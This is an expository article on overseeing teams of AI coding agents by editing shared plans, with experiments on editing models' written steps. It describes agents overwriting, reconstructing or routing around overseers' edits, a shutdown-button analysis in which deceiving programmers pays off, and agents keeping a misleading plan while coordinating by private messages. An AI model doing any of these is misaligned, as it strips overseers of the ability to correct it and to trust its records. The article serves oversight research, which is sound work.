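# Editing shared plans and task lists to oversee groups of AI agents

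## What a shared plan is and how an edit reaches the agents

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, using tools such as a file editor or a web browser to work towards a goal over many steps. Developers often have several agents work on one project, with or without a central coordinator, as a group called an agent collective. Each model works only from its context, the text it receives at a given call, so the group needs a shared place to keep track of what its members have decided and done. This is usually a written record outside the models, with a plan, a task list, assignments, status fields and notes. The whole record is called the task state, and the shared plan is the part that sets out the tasks, their order and who does them.

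Computer systems coordinated through shared records before language models existed. *CodeCRDT* (2025), a paper on agents that write code together, traces the practice to the "blackboard" of Hearsay-II, a speech-understanding program of the 1970s, to the shared memory of the Linda system (1985), and to robots that coordinate by leaving marks in their environment. More recently, engineers at Anthropic had one agent split a product specification into a task list. A second agent built the listed features one at a time and left files for the next session.

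A person might oversee a whole collective at once by reading and rewriting such a record. For this to work, the record must be legible, meaning that a person can tell from it what the collective is doing and will do next. The collective must also be corrigible, meaning that it accepts its overseers' corrections and does not resist or undo them. An edit to the plan changes what the agents do only if the software between the file and the models passes it on to the models.

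### The path of an edit

In an invented example, a coordinator, or orchestrator, and eight coding agents are moving an online shop to a new payment provider, working from a file of thirty tasks. Midway through, a person deletes task 14, "remove the old payment module", from the file because the accountants still need that module for refunds. The person also changes task 9 from "write a new currency converter" to "use the converter in the shared library". The arrangement is realistic. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of a manager with up to eight coding agents in one workspace.

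The person first has to save the edit. Then the agent or its scaffold (the ordinary software around a model that supplies its context, runs its tools and controls its loop) has to reread the file. The new text has to enter the model's context, and the model has to choose an action that fits it. The agents are writing to the same file during these steps, so the edit also has to remain there despite their changes.

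How an edit is saved depends on how the person makes it. In the planning tool that He, Kim and colleagues (2026) present in *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System*, a direct change to the plan takes effect exactly as the person made it, while a request typed in words goes to a planning model, which rewrites the plan. The rewritten plan may not match the request. In *AIPOM*, Kim, Mitra and colleagues (2025) introduced single faults into correct plans and compared ways of repairing them. When the repair was to remove a step from a multi-step arithmetic plan, GPT-4o with detailed written instructions recovered the correct structure 68% of the time, while deleting the step directly recovered it every time.

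An edit can also be lost because a person made it in the wrong file. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* advises users not to edit an agent team's configuration file by hand, because the software overwrites their changes the next time it updates the file. The task list is stored separately, and Anthropic suggests correcting a task's status there by hand if it gets stuck.

An edit saved to disk has no effect until something reads it. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *CoAgent* that new results are normally added to the end of an agent's context, while earlier text stays unchanged. An agent that has read a value therefore keeps treating it as current after someone changes it, until the agent rereads the source or the software adds a notice to its context. They recorded this effect on a live server cluster. One agent listed the services running a faulty software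 image so that it could repair them. Before it made the repairs, a second agent copied one of those services, including the faulty image. The first agent repaired only the services on its list, so the copy kept the faulty image, but both agents reported success.

How long an agent's view stays stale depends on how often it rereads the list. Suppose the eight agents reread only between tasks, every task takes 40 minutes, and each agent's next reread is equally likely to fall at any moment in the 40 minutes after an edit, independently of the others. An agent then takes 20 minutes on average to see the edit. The chance that all eight have seen it within *t* minutes is (*t*/40)⁸, so the last agent takes 40 × 8/9, or about 35.6, minutes on average, and the chance that all eight have seen it by the 20-minute mark is only 1 in 256. Uneven tasks lengthen the wait. If half the tasks take 20 minutes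 and half take 60, the average task still takes 40, but an agent's average wait rises to 25 minutes because the edit is more likely to land during a long task.

The effect of the delay depends on whether an agent has started the task. If nobody has started task 14, deleting it works almost at once, because the next free agent will not find it on the list. If an agent is halfway through removing the payment module, it will not reread the list until it has finished, which is too late to stop the removal.

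Rereading the file is not enough if the new text never reaches the agent that does the work. Many agents get their task from the orchestrator as a prompt and do not consult the list. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) describes a coding run in which the task required a change to a package's export list, but the agent responsible for that package was not told to make it and returned the file unchanged. The new wording of task 9 could fail to reach its agent in the same way if the orchestrator had already handed out the old wording or paraphrased the new wording badly. Even an agent that does reread the list usually has both versions in its context, with the old one above the new one.

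The model then has to choose an action, and its choice is probabilistic. When Lyu and colleagues had their software notify agents of relevant changes, an agent running on a cheap model misjudged whether a change mattered to it in 5% of trials. If eight agents each erred independently at that rate, about a third of edits (1 − 0.95⁸ = 34%) would be misjudged by at least one agent.

The last hazard is that the agents also write to the file that the person has just changed, marking tasks as done, adding notes and splitting tasks up. Liu, Chen and colleagues address the equivalent problem in program code by giving every file a version number. Their software records which version of each file an agent has read, and accepts a write only if all of those versions are still current. Otherwise it rejects the write and sends the agent the file's current content and a list of any other files it has read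 that have since changed. When the researchers only instructed agents to stay out of each other's files, the agents often disobeyed and silently overwrote one another's work. The average test pass rate per repository was 65% with instructions alone and 83% with the version check.

If the same rule covered the task list, a person's edit would be hard to miss, because any agent that had read the old list would have its next write to any file rejected until it read the new one. But eight agents updating their status in one file would keep blocking each other's writes in the same way, so a workable version would probably have to track single entries instead of the whole file. The check also only guarantees that an agent has the new text, which it may still not follow.

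Software of this kind also does not automatically give the overseer's edits priority. Lyu and colleagues rank the agents in a fixed order at launch, and each agent sees changes by those ranked before it but not by those ranked after it. They designed the scheme for agents of equal standing, and it is not obvious where a person would go in the order. If the person were ranked last, no agent would see their edits. If the person were ranked first, an edit would reach every agent that had read the entry. But if an agent had already replaced that entry outright, the software would record the person's text and leave the agent's text in the live file.

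### Kinds of edit, and what makes a plan binding

A person can edit a plan in several ways besides deleting and rewording tasks. Two tools, one from Kim and colleagues and one from He and colleagues, draw the plan as a graph of tasks. Users can add and delete tasks, change their descriptions, reassign them to other agents, and redraw the dependencies that fix their order. The later tool also lets users merge or split tasks. Another edit is to mark a task as stopped, which differs from deleting it. An agent that notices a deleted task is missing can't tell whether a person removed it, another agent lost it, or nobody thought of it. A task marked "stopped: accountants need this module" includes both the prohibition and the reason for it.

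How much these edits control the agents depends on who or what reads the plan. An advisory plan is text that agents receive and may depart from. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) describes the plans in coding agents' instructions as "only advisory and without enforcement", and suggests that their influence may fade as the context fills with error messages and file contents. With an enforced plan, ordinary software reads the plan to decide which step runs next and who runs it. OpenAI's Symphony works this way, using the statuses in an issue tracker to determine which tasks have an agent running on them.

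*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) compared the two arrangements. In one condition, a model wrote a plan and then worked with it in context. Between 12% and 68% of runs carried out the planned steps in order, depending on the model and the benchmark. Longer plans were followed less often. On a web-browsing benchmark, one model kept to 73% of its shortest plans and 6% of those with more than ten steps. In the other condition, a program read the type of plan the model had declared and started a matching procedure that fixed the order of steps. The figures from the first condition suggest that agents often depart from a plan that is only text in their context, but they do not measure responses to human edits, because the study tested single agents following their own plans.

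Most real systems enforce some parts of a plan in software and leave others for a model to interpret. In Claude Code's agent teams, software prevents two agents from claiming the same task and holds a task back until the tasks it depends on are complete, but a model still has to interpret the task's prose description. It is therefore more useful to ask which edits software can enforce than whether the whole system has an enforced plan.

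| Edit | Behaviour the person wants | What software can enforce | What still depends on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | No agent does the task | Nobody receives the task | Not doing the same work under another task |
| Add | Some agent does the task | An agent receives the task | Doing it properly |
| Reorder | One task finishes before another starts | The later task stays locked | Not starting the later work early, inside another task |
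| Reassign | A particular agent does the task | Only that agent can claim it | The former owner leaving it alone |
| Reword | Agents do the task in the new way | The new text reaches the agent | Following the new text |
| Mark as stopped | Work ceases and does not resume | No new claims; the running process ends | Not resuming it elsewhere |

Rewording is the weakest kind of edit, because software can deliver the new words but cannot make a model act on them. Stopping a task is stronger if a program reads the status field and acts on it. Otherwise, the model may ignore the word "stopped" as it may ignore any other text in the file.

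### Five outcomes and their traces in logs

To find out what happened to an edit, an investigator needs the plan file's version history, a record of what each agent read and when, the agents' actions, and their messages to one another, all timestamped by the same clock. Matching actions to planned steps takes care. Oota and colleagues use rules that pair each step with actions in the log and allow extra actions in between. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues sort coding actions into phases such as reproducing a bug or testing a fix, and two people who labelled 320 actions by hand agreed almost perfectly with the automatic labels. With such records, an investigator can distinguish five outcomes of an edit.

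*Tracking* means that the agents' behaviour changes as the edit requires, and because of the edit. In the shop example, the log would record an agent reading the new list and then doing work that leaves the old payment module in place and calls the converter in the shared library. The person's changes would still be in the file at the end. It is hard to tell whether the edit caused the change in behaviour, since an agent might have used the shared library anyway.

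*Ignoring* means that the agents carry on as though the edit had not happened. An agent may be working from a stale copy, in which case the log contains no read of the file after the save. Or it may have read the new version but acted on the old one, in which case the new text is in its context but its actions don't match it. Rereading the file more often or getting a notification would help only in the first case.

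*Overwriting* happens when an agent or a program writes over the edit. Suppose an agent finishes task 3 while holding the old list in its context, marks the task as done, and writes the entire list back. Task 14 reappears and task 9 regains its old wording. In the log, the agent's last read comes before the person's save and its write comes after. The edit would have survived if the agent had changed only the status field of task 3. The person may well not notice the loss, because an ordinary file system doesn't report it. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* includes a case in which one agent replaced a test file that another was using, and the second agent unknowingly continued with the wrong file.

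In *reconstruction*, the agent also restores what the person removed, but it draws on the original request, earlier text in its context, other files or habits from training. An agent might read the shortened list, compare it with a request to "replace the old payment system completely", and add a task called "tidy up legacy payment files". In this case the agent reads the new version before it writes, and the restored text often differs in wording from the deleted text. Sometimes the agent does the deleted step without adding it back to the list. Habit is the hardest source to identify. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues found that coding agents with no plan fell back on routines from their training, which partly overlapped with the standard plan. The best evidence for habit is therefore that agents perform the step in runs where no text mentioned it.

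*Routing around* means pursuing the old course through a path or channel that the edited record does not cover. The list stays as the person left it, but an agent removes the old payment module anyway, either as part of an unrelated task or because another agent asked it to in a direct message. An investigator who looked only at the plan file would mistake this for tracking. Such channels are common. In Claude Code's agent teams, members can message each other directly, and agents without the task list tools coordinate entirely by message. The evidence for routing around is in the messages, the tool calls and the finished code.

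One run can show more than one of these outcomes, as when seven agents track an edit and the eighth overwrites it an hour later. The labels also don't imply a motive. An agent that routes around a deletion may never have learned of it, and the only way to find out is to check the agent's reads and messages.

### Measuring the effect of an edit

A single log can establish that an agent read the new list and then behaved as the person wanted. It cannot establish that the agent would have behaved differently with the old list. That takes a comparison between runs with the edit and otherwise similar runs without it. If B is the behaviour that the person wants, then

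Edit effect = P(B given the edit) − P(B without it).

In an example, again with invented numbers, a person deletes a step from the plan, and the agents omit it in 70 of 100 runs. With the original plan, they omit it in 25 of 100 runs, perhaps because they run out of time or do not think it necessary. The edit effect is therefore 45 percentage points, not 70. Samples of this size give a fairly rough estimate, with a standard 95% interval of about 33 to 57 points.

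The baseline can reverse the verdict on a system. If agents with the original plan omitted the step in 68 of 100 runs, the same 70 omissions would show an effect of 2 points, which is indistinguishable from no effect. But an edit that succeeds in only 30 of 100 runs has a substantial effect if the behaviour never occurs without it.

The runs with and without the edit have to be alike in everything else. Records from everyday use seldom are, because people tend to edit a plan when something is already going wrong. An experimenter can avoid this problem by choosing at random which runs receive the edit. Making a harmless change of similar size in the other runs also helps, since saving the file alone may prompt the agents to reread it. Each run counts as one observation, however many agents it has, because agents that share a list also share its errors. If one of eight agents overwrites the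 edit with the old text, the other seven will read the old text too.

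## Theory: whether a collective's goal lies in its written plan

A person who edits a shared plan usually wants the collective to pursue a different goal, or to pursue the same goal in a different way. Whether the edit can do this depends on where the goal is. If the goal lies in the shared plan, changing the plan changes the goal. But each agent may also carry the goal separately, for instance as a copy of the user's original request in its context. The plan is then only one of several texts that the agent takes into account, and editing it may change little. Philosophers, anthropologists and computer scientists debated versions of this question, mostly about people, long before anyone ran teams of language models.

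### The case for editing the record

In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) make a well-known argument that a written record can be part of a mind. They imagine Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes new information in a notebook that he carries everywhere. To see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address in his notebook, finds that it is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Inga, whose memory is healthy, recalls the address and walks to the same place. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga. If Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she thought about it, then Otto believed it before he opened the notebook, and part of his belief is on paper. They then imagine Twin Otto, who is identical to Otto from the skin inwards but has written "51st Street" in his notebook, so he walks there instead.

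Clark and Chalmers list the features that make the notebook count as part of Otto's mind. He rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant, he can easily get at its contents, and he automatically accepts what he reads. He also endorsed each entry at some point, although Clark and Chalmers are unsure whether a belief requires this. A coding agent that starts every session with an empty context depends on its task list at least as heavily as Otto depends on his notebook. The description fits less well if an agent rereads the list only between long tasks, because it then acts without consulting the list most of the time, or if it checks each entry against the user's request, because it then doesn't accept the entries automatically.

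A person's edit to the plan also differs from Otto's own notebook entries because the agents never endorsed it. Clark and Chalmers raise a similar case, in which somebody has tampered with the notebook, and leave it open. For oversight, whether Otto would walk to the new address matters more than whether he would truly believe it. He would probably walk there unless he noticed something odd, such as unfamiliar handwriting.

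Otto is one person, whereas a collective has many members who may disagree. Christian List and Philip Pettit explain in *Group Agency* (2011) how a group's position can differ from that of most of its members. Suppose three agents in the online shop must decide whether to remove the old payment module. They agree to remove it only if the new system handles refunds and no other code uses the module. Agent A thinks both conditions hold. Agent B thinks the new system handles refunds but other code uses the module, and agent C thinks the reverse. Each condition has a majority of two to one, but only A thinks both hold. If the group votes on each condition separately, it commits itself to a removal that B and C oppose.

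A group that wants to act consistently therefore needs a way to settle its position and keep to it, whatever its members think individually, and a shared plan can provide one. A person could then change the group's position by editing the plan, without changing any member's mind, as long as the members act on the plan and not on their own opinions.

Michael Bratman's work on shared intention in the early 1990s gives the written plan a smaller role. On his account, two people share an intention to paint a house if each intends that they paint it together through individual plans that fit together, and if all of this is common knowledge between them. If one means to paint the whole house red and the other blue, their plans do not fit. A written plan can help make such details compatible and known to everyone, but the shared intention consists of the individuals' linked intentions, so editing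 the plan changes what the group intends only if it changes what the members intend.

Barbara Grosz and Sarit Kraus developed a related account for computer agents in *Collaborative Plans for Complex Group Action* (1996). In their SharedPlans model, a group with a complete plan has a mutually believed recipe for the task, and some member or subgroup is committed to each step. Most plans are incomplete most of the time, and the members are committed to filling in what is missing. They also intend the whole task to succeed, which gives them a reason to help with one another's steps. An agent built this way would be helpful, but it could easily mistake a deleted step for a gap to fill, because it is committed to completing the plan.

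### The case against

Anthropological studies of work led to a more basic objection, that plans do not control action. Suchman's *Plans and Situated Actions* (1985), a study for Xerox published as a book in 1987, begins by contrasting two ways to navigate. A European navigator charts a course and relates every move to it. If something unexpected happens, he changes the chart before he responds. A navigator from Truk, in Micronesia, starts with only an objective and steers by the wind, the waves and the stars. He can point to his destination at any moment but cannot describe his course. Someone could redirect the European by altering his chart, but could redirect the Trukese navigator, who has no chart, only by giving him a new destination.

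Suchman argued that all purposeful action is fundamentally like that of the Trukese navigator, even when people have made a plan. She compared a plan to a map, which a traveller uses while also looking at the terrain. On this view, deleting a step from a plan is like erasing a road from a map, because a traveller who can see the road may still take it.

*What are plans for?* (Agre and Chapman, 1988) distinguished between treating a plan as a program and treating it as a communication. Software that runs a program carries out each step mechanically and hands control back to the planner when it gets stuck. Someone who receives a communication has to work out what it means in their situation, and uses it as one resource among several. As an example, Agre and Chapman gave three people who did not know the area one sentence of directions from a flat in Boston to a subway station about three blocks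 away. The directions omitted a detour around a fence, and one of the streets they named had no sign nearby, but all three people found the station. People can use such short plans because they fill in whatever is missing. This is a problem for an overseer who wants to remove a step, because a reader who fills in missing steps may fill in the deleted one too.

Agre and Chapman also videotaped pairs of people playing cooperative video games. When one player called "Turn left!", the other often did something else first, such as killing a monster on the right, and neither player regarded this as disobedience. In one game, a player said "Don't go below that line" because monsters would attack anyone who did. Nobody withdrew the instruction, but everyone eventually went below the line because they all understood that it was time to go after the monsters.

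An agent might treat a task marked "stopped: accountants need this module" in the same way, and resume removing the module when it saw signs that the accountants had finished with it. That might be good or bad judgement, but the agent would be deciding when the person's instruction had expired.

Chapman's *Penguins Can Make Cake* made the stronger claim that activity does not require plans. He and Agre had built Pengi, a program that played a video game by responding to the current state of the screen. Its moves could look like the steps of a plan, but it had no plan that an overseer could edit to redirect it.

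Schmidt (1999), in *Of maps and scripts*, replied that researchers had generalised too far from small groups and from situations in which something had gone wrong. One study he criticised was Suchman's (1983) of an accounting office, where the original purchase order had gone missing and two clerks had to work out which of its items the company had already paid for. Schmidt objected that the case showed how people recover from a breakdown but gave little evidence of how they use a procedure on an ordinary day.

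Schmidt's own main example was a factory that coordinated its work with kanban cards. Each card was an order for a batch of a particular part, and the rules forbade making a part without one. Workers who received a card normally made the batch without asking whether it made sense, so Schmidt compared the cards to a script. The workers could still adapt the system when demand shifted. For example, a forklift operator who had heard about a rush order might pocket the card for a rarely used part, delaying production of that part until he put the card back. He was in effect editing a shared record, and the edit took hold because the workers got their production orders from the cards.

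Schmidt concluded that some plans work as maps and others as scripts, depending on how far people can work out the dependencies between tasks in advance. This seems right, and if so, neither view holds for every group. The evidence is also about people, who answer to their colleagues and managers in ways that software agents do not. Agre and Chapman said they did not know whether robots would use plans as people do. The question therefore has to be asked about particular systems and kinds of edit.

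### A test for where the goal lies

Interventionist theories of causation, which the philosopher James Woodward set out in *Making Things Happen* (2003), suggest a test for whether a collective's goal lies in its record. Roughly, on these theories, one thing causes another if changing the first, and nothing else that matters, would change the second. By this test, the goal lies in the record to the extent that changing the record, with all else fixed, changes what the collective does. The new behaviour must also match the content of the edit, because filling the record with gibberish might stop all the agents without showing that the record contained their goal.

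Twin Otto passes this test for the address, because he differs from Otto only in his notebook and walks to the street written there. An overseer who only sees agents doing what is in their plan has much weaker evidence, since the plan and the behaviour may both come from the original request. Suppose two collectives receive the same request, write the same plan, and carry out one step of it in 95 of 100 runs. Agents in the first collective take the step from the plan. Agents in the second never read the plan and work out the step from the request, as the planner did. After a person deletes the step from both plans, the first collective carries it out in only 5 of 100 runs, while the second still does so in 95. The edit effect is 90 percentage points in the first collective and zero in the second, although plan and behaviour matched equally well in both before the edit.

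A record can also match behaviour because it was written afterwards. The clerks in the accounting office first established what had happened and then completed the paperwork to fit. Suchman observes that people also use instructions afterwards to describe what they did, and that such descriptions omit everything they did that was not in the instructions. If an agent does extra work and then adds it to the plan, already marked as done, the plan matches the work perfectly even though it had no influence on it.

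In many systems, agents have both the request and the plan, and the effect of an edit depends on how they combine the two. The table lists four simple rules agents might follow and what they would do under each if a person edited the plan but not the request.

| Agents carry out a step if it is in | Step added to the plan only | Step deleted from the plan only |
|---|---|---|
| The plan | They do it | They drop it |
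| The request | They do not do it | They still do it |
| Either text | They do it | They still do it |
| Both texts | They do not do it | They drop it |

Each rule gives a different pair of results, so an investigator could tell the rules apart by trying both additions and deletions. Deletions alone would not be enough, because they would fail both with agents that ignore the plan and with agents that follow it only when it adds work. Agents that try to be thorough might well carry out a step if either text contains it, which would make work easier to add than to remove. Real agents will be less regular than any of these rules, so the investigator would need many runs of each kind and would need to make sure nobody messages the orchestrator about the edit.

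### Correcting a plan and correcting a goal

Twin Otto's notebook gives the wrong address for the museum, but his wish to see the exhibition does not depend on that entry. When he arrives at 51st Street and finds no museum, he will presumably ask for directions and walk on to 53rd Street. The false entry changes his route for a while but not his goal. An edit to a shared plan can likewise fail to change a group's goal. If the user's request was to "replace the old payment system completely", deleting task 14, the removal of the old payment module, changes the plan but not that goal.

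Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, asked what it would take for an AI system to let its programmers correct its goal. They define a corrigible agent as one that accepts correction, does not try to manipulate or deceive its programmers, and tends to repair broken safety measures or at least report the breakage. It also preserves the programmers' ability to correct the system as it creates new agents, which must be corrigible too.

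These requirements are demanding when the correction is an edit to a shared plan. The agents would have to leave a deletion in place, avoid writing entries that mislead the overseer, and report it if one of them accidentally overwrote an edit. They would also have to pass the correction on to any agents they started later, so an orchestrator that followed the edit but briefed new agents with the original request would not meet the requirements.

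Soares and colleagues argue that agents have reason to resist correction by default. They consider an agent that chooses whatever action maximises the expected value of some goal, U. If its programmers want to change the goal to U\*, the agent evaluates the change by its current goal, U. It will achieve less of U if it stops pursuing U, so it has a reason to prevent the change. It has this reason even if it knows that the programmers meant to give it U\* from the start.

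They work through the argument for an agent with a shutdown button. The agent acts, the programmers either press the button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. Suppose the agent can take a blocking action, such as deceiving the programmers, that makes them less likely to press the button. By the agent's own goal, blocking is worthwhile if

δ × (v − c) > p × χ.

Here δ is the amount by which blocking raises the probability that nobody presses the button, and p is that probability without blocking. The agent receives v if it blocks and nobody presses the button, and c if somebody presses it. The agent loses χ by blocking. With the invented values δ = 0.2, v = 9, c = 4, p = 0.5 and χ = 1, the left side is 1 and the right side is 0.5, so the agent gains by blocking. It would not gain if c were 6.5 or more. But if the designers set c too high, the agent gains by getting its button pressed,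 perhaps by misbehaving on purpose. Soares and colleagues found a value of c that removes both incentives in a simple version of the problem, but they knew of no design that met all of their requirements.

*A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* emphasises that these results follow directly from maximising expected utility, with no unusual assumptions about agents. They don't require the agent to be hostile towards its programmers. An agent that restores a deleted step may be doing something similar on a small scale, comparing the finished work with and without the step and judging both by the original request. If the step makes the work more complete and is easy to restore, the agent has a reason to restore it, even if it doesn't think about the overseer.

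An agent that also gives weight to the overseer's wishes has to guess whether the deletion was deliberate. Suppose it gains 3 units of value by restoring a step that someone deleted by accident, and loses 6 by restoring one that the person removed on purpose. If *q* is the probability it assigns to a deliberate deletion, restoring the step has positive expected value when 3(1 − *q*) > 6*q*, or *q* < 1/3. If agents in the system often overwrite one another's entries, a deletion without a note could easily leave *q* that low. A note explaining the deletion should raise *q* well above the threshold.

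Soares and colleagues warn, however, that this kind of uncertainty does not make an agent corrigible. They imagine an agent that drugs people because its goal is to maximise their internal satisfaction. It would have an incentive to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist being turned off. Likewise, a coding agent could accept that a person deleted a step on purpose but still judge success only by the original request, and so regard the deletion as the person's mistake.

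Soares and colleagues were writing about powerful future systems, and current language models probably don't maximise any fixed goal of this kind. But an agent doesn't need to be powerful to restore a step, only to have access to the request and the list. The argument gives a reason to expect some reconstruction, but no estimate of how often it will happen. Training models to follow their most recent instructions should make it less common.

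Reconstruction can also be useful. Managers at Schmidt's factory were delighted to learn that workers had been breaking the literal rules of the card system, and the chief executive said the company would otherwise have gone bust. An agent uses the same kind of judgement when it restores a carelessly deleted step. But an overseer who relies on agents to repair careless edits will have trouble getting them to leave a deliberate but odd-looking edit alone. To correct the goal itself, the overseer has to change the text that states it, wherever agents will look.

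### Whether the record is informative

To oversee agents through a shared plan, the overseer must also be able to understand the plan, and a readable record can still omit a great deal. Agre and Chapman's players could communicate with a single "No!" because they were watching the same screen and knew the game well. An overseer who reads the agents' notes may lack the background that makes those notes clear to the agents.

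Suchman found a misunderstanding of this sort when she studied people using a photocopier with a computerised help system. The system displayed instructions and changed the display when it detected certain actions. One pair of users had to close the "document cover" but closed a larger part of the machine instead, which returned the system to an earlier instruction. They took the change of display as a sign that they had done the step correctly, and so entered a loop without realising it. An overseer who edits a task and then sees its status change could make the same mistake by assuming that the agents have understood the edit.

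Oversight can also make a record less informative. If overseers delete entries they dislike, or developers train agents to write plans that overseers approve of, agents can win approval by changing either what they do or what they write. A vague entry such as "clean up payment code" gives an overseer less to object to than "remove the old payment module". Soares and colleagues object to penalties for deception on similar grounds. If an agent still has an incentive to deceive, a penalty encourages it to look for ways to mislead people that the definition of deception does not cover.

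Managing Research Library's glossary entry *plan* summarises an argument by Cohen and March (1974) that plans in human organisations often serve as symbols and advertisements. An organisation that is failing, or does not know how it is doing, can use a plan to give observers a different impression.

The main reply to this worry is that the agents need the record themselves. If an agent marks "move the refund data" as done when it is not, another agent will start a task that depends on the data and fail. A false entry does more harm when more agents rely on it. Schmidt describes how a Danish company, Foss Electric, came to depend on such a record. Eleven of its programmers were working on a system that grew to about 200,000 lines of code, and they lost track of the project so badly that they almost abandoned their goals for the software. They recovered by introducing several procedures, including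 a standard bug report form, and keeping copies in a binder that everyone could consult. People who need such a binder to find out which bugs remain have a good reason to keep it accurate.

But this reason applies only to information that others in the group use. Other agents may need to know that a task is finished, but not why an agent did it or what side effects it had, which the overseer may want to know. Agents can also develop a shorthand that they understand but the overseer does not. In the factory, the card system kept coordinating production while operators held cards back, and the managers learned of this only later.

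The reply fails completely if the agents can coordinate somewhere else. If they can message one another directly, they can share accurate information there and leave a misleading plan for the overseer without hurting their work. They would have more reason to do so if the overseer's edits to the plan often disrupted that work. Overseers can check for this by removing the plan for some runs. If the agents coordinate just as well without it, their need to coordinate is not what keeps it accurate.

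### When theory predicts tracking

Theory gives the strongest reason to expect agents to follow an edit when all four of these conditions hold. The agents need the record to do the work, as the factory workers needed their cards. They see the edit before they act. No other source, such as an old set of notes or a habit from training, restores the previous content. The edit also agrees with the agents' assigned goal.

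An edit can meet either of the last two conditions without meeting the other. An edit that fits the goal can still fail because an agent finds the old step in its notes and copies it back. Even if no agent has kept a copy, one can work out the old step again from a goal that still requires it.

In the online shop, the edit telling agents to use the shared currency converter should work fairly well once they have read it. The request to replace the payment system does not depend on which converter they use, so the main risk is that an agent writes its own out of habit. Deleting task 14 should work less well, because keeping the old module conflicts with the request to replace the old system "completely". The person could remove the conflict by changing the request to "replace the old payment system, but keep the old module for refunds" and making sure every agent receives the new version.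 If the agents still removed the module as often as before, the conflict was probably not the cause, and an investigator should look for another source of the old step or check whether the agents read the plan.

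## Experiments that edit a model's written intermediate steps

Most experiments on whether written text controls a model's behaviour have used single models and short tasks, which are much easier to control than a team of agents working on a project. The model writes intermediate steps, such as a checklist or a chain of reasoning, the researchers edit them, and the model then gives its answer. The steps stand in for the agents' plan, and the answer for their actions.

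In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) ran the version of this experiment closest to plan editing. They edited structured records that a person could easily read and change. They chose tasks in which a fixed rule turns the record into a decision, so after any edit there is exactly one answer the model should reach.

### Editing a checklist

In one task, a model grades a student's answer to a chemistry question by marking each item on a checklist as true or false. The grade is the number of true items. One student had explained why each further electron is harder to remove from a silicon atom. Qwen-3 8B, a model with about 8 billion parameters, marked seven of the eight items as true and gave a grade of 7. The researchers then changed one item, on whether the student had correctly related potential energy to ionisation energy, from true to false. They kept the question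 and the student's answer the same, and gave the model the edited checklist as the start of its own response, so that it only had to add the grade. The model gave a grade of 6, which was correct for the edited checklist.

The other three tasks work the same way. In fact-checking, the model answers yes-or-no questions about a claim and then judges whether the claim is supported or refuted. In table checking, it writes a query that tests a statement against a table and then reports the query's result. In code tracing, it lists the values of a program's variables line by line and then gives the program's output. One example program adds 1 to its input and doubles the result. For an input of 3, the correct trace shows an intermediate value of 4, and the output is 8. If the researchers change the 4 to a 7, the model should answer 14.

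If the model's own record was right, the researchers introduced an error that implied a different answer, and if it contained mistakes, they replaced it with the correct version.

They tested 12 open models, which anyone can download and run, from the Qwen 3, Llama 3, Falcon 3 and Gemma 2 families. The models have 1.7 billion to 235 billion parameters, date from 2024 and 2025, and are much weaker than the best current ones. To make the comparison between families fair, the researchers switched off Qwen 3's reasoning mode, in which the model writes out a long train of thought before it answers.

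Two measures summarise the results. F_ID is the share of cases in which the model's answer follows from its own unedited record. F_Strong is the share in which, in addition, the model's answer after the edit follows from the edited record. A high F_ID is only weak evidence that the record controls the answer, since the model may derive both from the question. The gap between the two measures is the share of cases in which the answer followed from the record before the edit but not after it. If Qwen-3 8B had repeated its grade of 7, the silicon example would have counted towards F_ID only.

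The models always gave their most probable answer instead of sampling one at random, so a model given back its unedited checklist should produce the same answer again. If the answer changes after an edit, the edit almost certainly caused the change.

### How often edits took hold

The table shows the results of Somov and colleagues, averaged over the 12 models. The last column shows the share of matching answers that no longer matched after the edit, calculated by dividing the gap by F_ID.

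| Task | Average F_ID | Average F_Strong | Matching answers lost after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading | 0.63 | 0.46 | 28% |
| Fact-checking | 0.70 | 0.46 | 35% |
| Table checking | 0.29 | 0.22 | 25% |
| Code tracing | 0.46 | 0.23 | 51% |

Somov and colleagues put the average gap at about 18 to 23 percentage points on grading, fact-checking and code tracing. That range fits their results for 11 of the models, and including the largest, Qwen3-235B, raises the top to 24. The gap on table checking is only 7 points, but the models' answers matched their own queries only 29% of the time on that task before the edit, so the match rate could not fall far. Of the answers that did match, a quarter stopped matching after the edit, about the same share as in grading.

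The models behind these averages differed widely. On code tracing, Qwen3-235B had an F_ID of 0.74 and an F_Strong of 0.16, so almost four in five of its matching answers no longer matched after the edit. The smallest Qwen model lost only 13 points on the same task, but it started at 0.26. On grading, the larger models did better than the smaller ones, with a gap of 6 points for Llama-3.1 70B and 10 for Qwen-3 32B, compared with 36 for Gemma-2 2B.

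Edits therefore seem to have been more effective on more capable models in grading, but less effective on them in code tracing. Somov and colleagues suggest that this depends on whether the model can get the answer another way. A grade is a count of the items on the checklist, so a model has little else to use. A capable model can work out a program's output from the source code without looking at the trace. It can also judge many claims without a checklist, and the models that attempted the fact-checking task without one were right 82% of the time on average. This fits the theoretical expectation that agents follow an edit more reliably if they need the record to do the work.

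A shared plan probably resembles the code trace more than the grading checklist, because a capable agent can often work out the next step from the user's request. However, agents may have less reason to disregard the deletion of a task from a plan than a false step in a trace, because the deletion does not make a false claim. If a trace gives 7 as the sum of 3 and 1, a model that still answers 8 is right about the program.

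### Introducing errors and correcting them

Somov and colleagues found that the models' answers followed edits that introduced an error more often than edits that corrected one. The difference was clearest on grading and table checking, also appeared on code tracing, and was smallest on fact-checking.

This is a problem for overseers, because people mostly edit a record when something in it is wrong. A developer who tested agents by planting errors in a plan and found that the agents followed them would also overestimate how reliably they accept corrections. If the pattern holds for a record that several agents write to, one agent's mistake could spread through the group more easily than a person's correction of it.

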